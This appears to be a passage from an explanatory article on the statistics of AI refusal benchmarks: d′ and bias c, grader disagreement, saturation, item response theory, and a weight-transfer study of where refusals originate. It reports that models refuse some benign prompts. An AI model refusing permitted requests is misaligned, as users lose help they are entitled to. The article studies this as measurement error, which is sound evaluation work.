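That figure makes the grader look worse than it was for calculating d′, which depends only on whether a response counts as a refusal. Most of the disagreements were about "safe help", where the model withholds something harmful but offers an alternative. The person used this label 27 times, and the grader agreed in only 5 of those cases. But the grader labeled 15 of the other 22 "compliance", which also counts as a non-refusal. The published breakdown implies that the person and the grader disagreed about refusal in 10 to 14 of the 105 cases, or about 10% to 13%.

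That is still a lot for a test with 8 unsafe requests. Even with a perfect grader, if a model always responds to one unsafe request with safe help, its d′ falls as much as if it had complied. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how models decline requests. The study also excluded empty responses caused by a provider's own filter, although blocking an unsafe request prevents harm as effectively as refusing it.

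### Why the finding about system prompts holds up

Gupta and Tanwisuth warn that using different sets of requests limits comparisons of absolute d′ between models. They repeated their analysis on the 850 requests for the ten open models alone, and on the same 28 requests for all 13 models. The table shows partial eta squared for each factor, which is the share it explains of the variation not explained by the other factors.

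| Analysis | Family, d′ | Family, c | Clarity, d′ | Clarity, c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 models, all available requests | 8.0% | 28.6% | 1.4% | 18.8% |
| 10 models, 850 requests | 6.3% | 36.0% | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 13 models, same 28 requests | 6.0% | 21.5% | 1.3% | 9.8% |

System prompts affected c more than d′ in every row. The three analyses show that this result does not come from giving the frontier models fewer requests, but they are not independent confirmations because they share models and requests.

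Even 28 requests can support this finding because it compares each model with itself. Suppose the 8 unsafe requests include one that Claude Opus 5.5 handles badly. This lowers its hit rate under both Answer and Refuse prompts, so most of the effect cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. The same is true if the grader misreads the way Claude usually declines. But if GPT-6 Astra handles that unsafe request well, the full effect remains when the two models' hit rates are compared.

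Cancellation isn't complete, because a system prompt may affect some requests more than others. But the finding also draws on 13 models, ten of which answered 850 requests. If Refuse prompts had no real effect, the chance that all 13 models would shift in the same direction would be 1 in 4,096. (That somewhat overstates the evidence, since several of the models are related.)

Large gaps between the open models are also credible, because those models all answered the same 850 requests. Gemma 4 31B scored 3.02 and the weakest model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 0.98. The gap of 0.08 between Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B is too small to rank them with any confidence.

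### When most prompts no longer separate models

A longer test can have a similar problem if it is saturated, meaning that nearly every model passes nearly every prompt. Stanford's AIMS lab publishes the responses of 81 models to the 450 XSTest prompts by Röttger and colleagues, and labels this dataset saturated. It labels Röttger and colleagues' original results for five model configurations as not saturated. Both datasets use the same prompts, so saturation depends on which models are tested.

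Psychologists use item response theory to measure how useful a test question is. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. In the paper's version, a prompt's information about a model is *a*² × *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the model's probability of passing and *a* measures how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. For the same *a*, a prompt that the model has a 50% chance of passing gives about 13 times as much information as one it has a 98% chance of passing.

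Taking a small sample from a saturated test is especially risky. Suppose only 20 of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts still separate the leading models. A random sample of 8 unsafe prompts will include none of them about 42% of the time, and then these models all get the same hit rate. About 39% of the time it will include exactly one, and that prompt alone determines how the models rank on unsafe requests.

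*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) measured how well small samples of prompts reproduce the ranking from a full benchmark. Models were ranked in groups of ten, using either random prompts or an adaptive method that chooses each prompt based on the model's earlier responses. The table gives the average correlation with the full ranking, where 1 means the same order.

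| Benchmark | Prompts used | Random | Adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Seventeen random HarmBench prompts reproduced the full ranking better than 51 prompts from Anthropic Red Team, on which 67 of 77 models scored above 95%. Stewart and colleagues classify Anthropic Red Team and SimpleSafetyTests as saturated, but not HarmBench.

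These results are consistent with the claim that 28 prompts are too few, as is Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' finding that about ten adaptively chosen prompts gave correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 on three benchmarks. A correlation that high can still leave many neighbouring models in the wrong order. If ten models swap places in pairs, first with second, third with fourth and so on, the correlation is still 0.94. The models in these studies also differ widely, from small open models to the leading commercial ones, so much of their order is far easier to recover than the order of three frontier models.

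Models with similar scores on a short test can also behave differently. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that a 40-prompt test could not separate on any of the eight benchmarks. The typical pair still differed on 1,052 of the about 5,000 prompts in the full set.

An evaluator can check a ranking's stability by repeatedly recalculating it from random subsets of the prompts. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) did this for an 899-question exam. The leading model stayed first in 94% of random half-samples, but gaps of less than about 2 percentage points were too small to establish an order. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) instead compares the spread of the top scores with their uncertainty. On Math-500, the leaders scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a range within the uncertainty.

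### Choosing prompts by how models respond

Evaluators can respond to saturation by keeping only the prompts on which models disagree. This can make a small test more informative, but it can also bias the results. Suppose models A and B each fail 10% of prompts, independently. If an evaluator keeps only the prompts that A failed, A will score 0% and B will score 90%, although the two are equally good.

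Fonseca Rivera et al. and Spagliardi et al. avoided this by choosing prompts using one group of models and testing the selection on another. Spagliardi et al. also caution that a prompt's difficulty and its power to separate models are specific to the models used to estimate them. A selection that works well for this year's models may therefore need replacing next year.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, selected prompts using the same models they then studied. To find which parts of a model store its tendency to refuse, they copied some of the weights of a safety-trained model into a similar model without that training. They kept only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered, up to 30 per test. They filtered benign prompts similarly, which left only 5 or 18 in some tests.

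This filtering makes sense for tracing where refusals come from, but it determines some of the results in advance. In the responses used for selection, the safety-trained model refused every remaining harmful prompt. If the benign filter worked the same way, the model also refused every remaining benign prompt. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate would then both be 100%, however good its judgement was on ordinary requests.

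The selection can also pick up chance differences, because the models generated their responses at a temperature of 0.6. A prompt that both models refuse half the time has a 25% chance of passing the filter, even though their refusal rates on it are the same.

Zong and colleagues repeated the experiment for one pair of models with 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, filtered in the same way. Copying the feed-forward weights, which process each token separately, led to 61 refusals of harmful prompts and 33 of benign ones. Copying the attention weights, which combine information from different tokens, led to 8 and 2, respectively. The feed-forward weights clearly transferred more refusals, as they had in the smaller tests. But d′ is about 0.7 in both cases, so there is no sign that they transferred more of the ability to tell harmful prompts from benign ones.

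A finer ranking in the same study is less certain. The researchers divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers and copied one block at a time. The block with layers 8 to 11 ranked first for refusals in all six original tests, but it led by only one refusal out of 30 prompts in four of them and won on a tie-break in the other two. It ranked first again in the larger test, with 13 refusals to 11 for the next block. This consistency is better evidence than any single margin, although the tests involve only two pairs of models.

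The researchers acknowledge that the larger test shows only that the results hold for more prompts of the same filtered kind. Testing whether they hold more generally would require prompts chosen without looking at either model's responses. Where filtering is necessary, rerunning the models on the selected prompts and scoring only the new responses would at least remove the chance differences from the first run.
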